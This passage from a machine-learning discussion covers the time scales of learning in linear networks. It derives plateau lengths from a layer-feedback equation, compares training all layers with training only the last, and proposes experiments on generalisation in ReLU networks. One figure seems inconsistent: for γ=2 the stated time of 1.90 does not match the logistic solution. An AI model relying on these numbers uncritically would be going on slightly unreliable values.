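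In a two-layer linear network with s₀ = 0.001, doubling γ from 1 to 2 shortens the time to reach half the final strength by 45%, from 3.45 to 1.90. If one layer stays frozen, there is no feedback between layers, and the equation becomes ds/dt = c²(γ − s), where c is the strength of the frozen layer. The plateau disappears, and doubling γ no longer affects the time to reach half the final strength. If the same feedback drives learning in a ReLU network, there should be a similar contrast between training all its layers and training only the last.

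Depth gives a further prediction. For D balanced linear layers, the equation is

ds/dt = D s^(2 − 2/D) (γ − s)

With γ = 1, reducing s₀ from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies the time to half strength by about 1.3 in a two-layer network and by 2.3 in a three-layer one. A search for useful features might also produce plateaus, but there is no reason to expect it to reproduce these ratios.

To connect the mechanism to generalisation, the experiment would need to use noisy targets and measure test error throughout training. The linear theory predicts that test error reaches a minimum before the network fits the surplus components. If feedback between layers causes this minimum in a ReLU network, changing γ or s₀ should move it by about the amount the equation gives, and it should no longer depend on either when all but the last layer are frozen.
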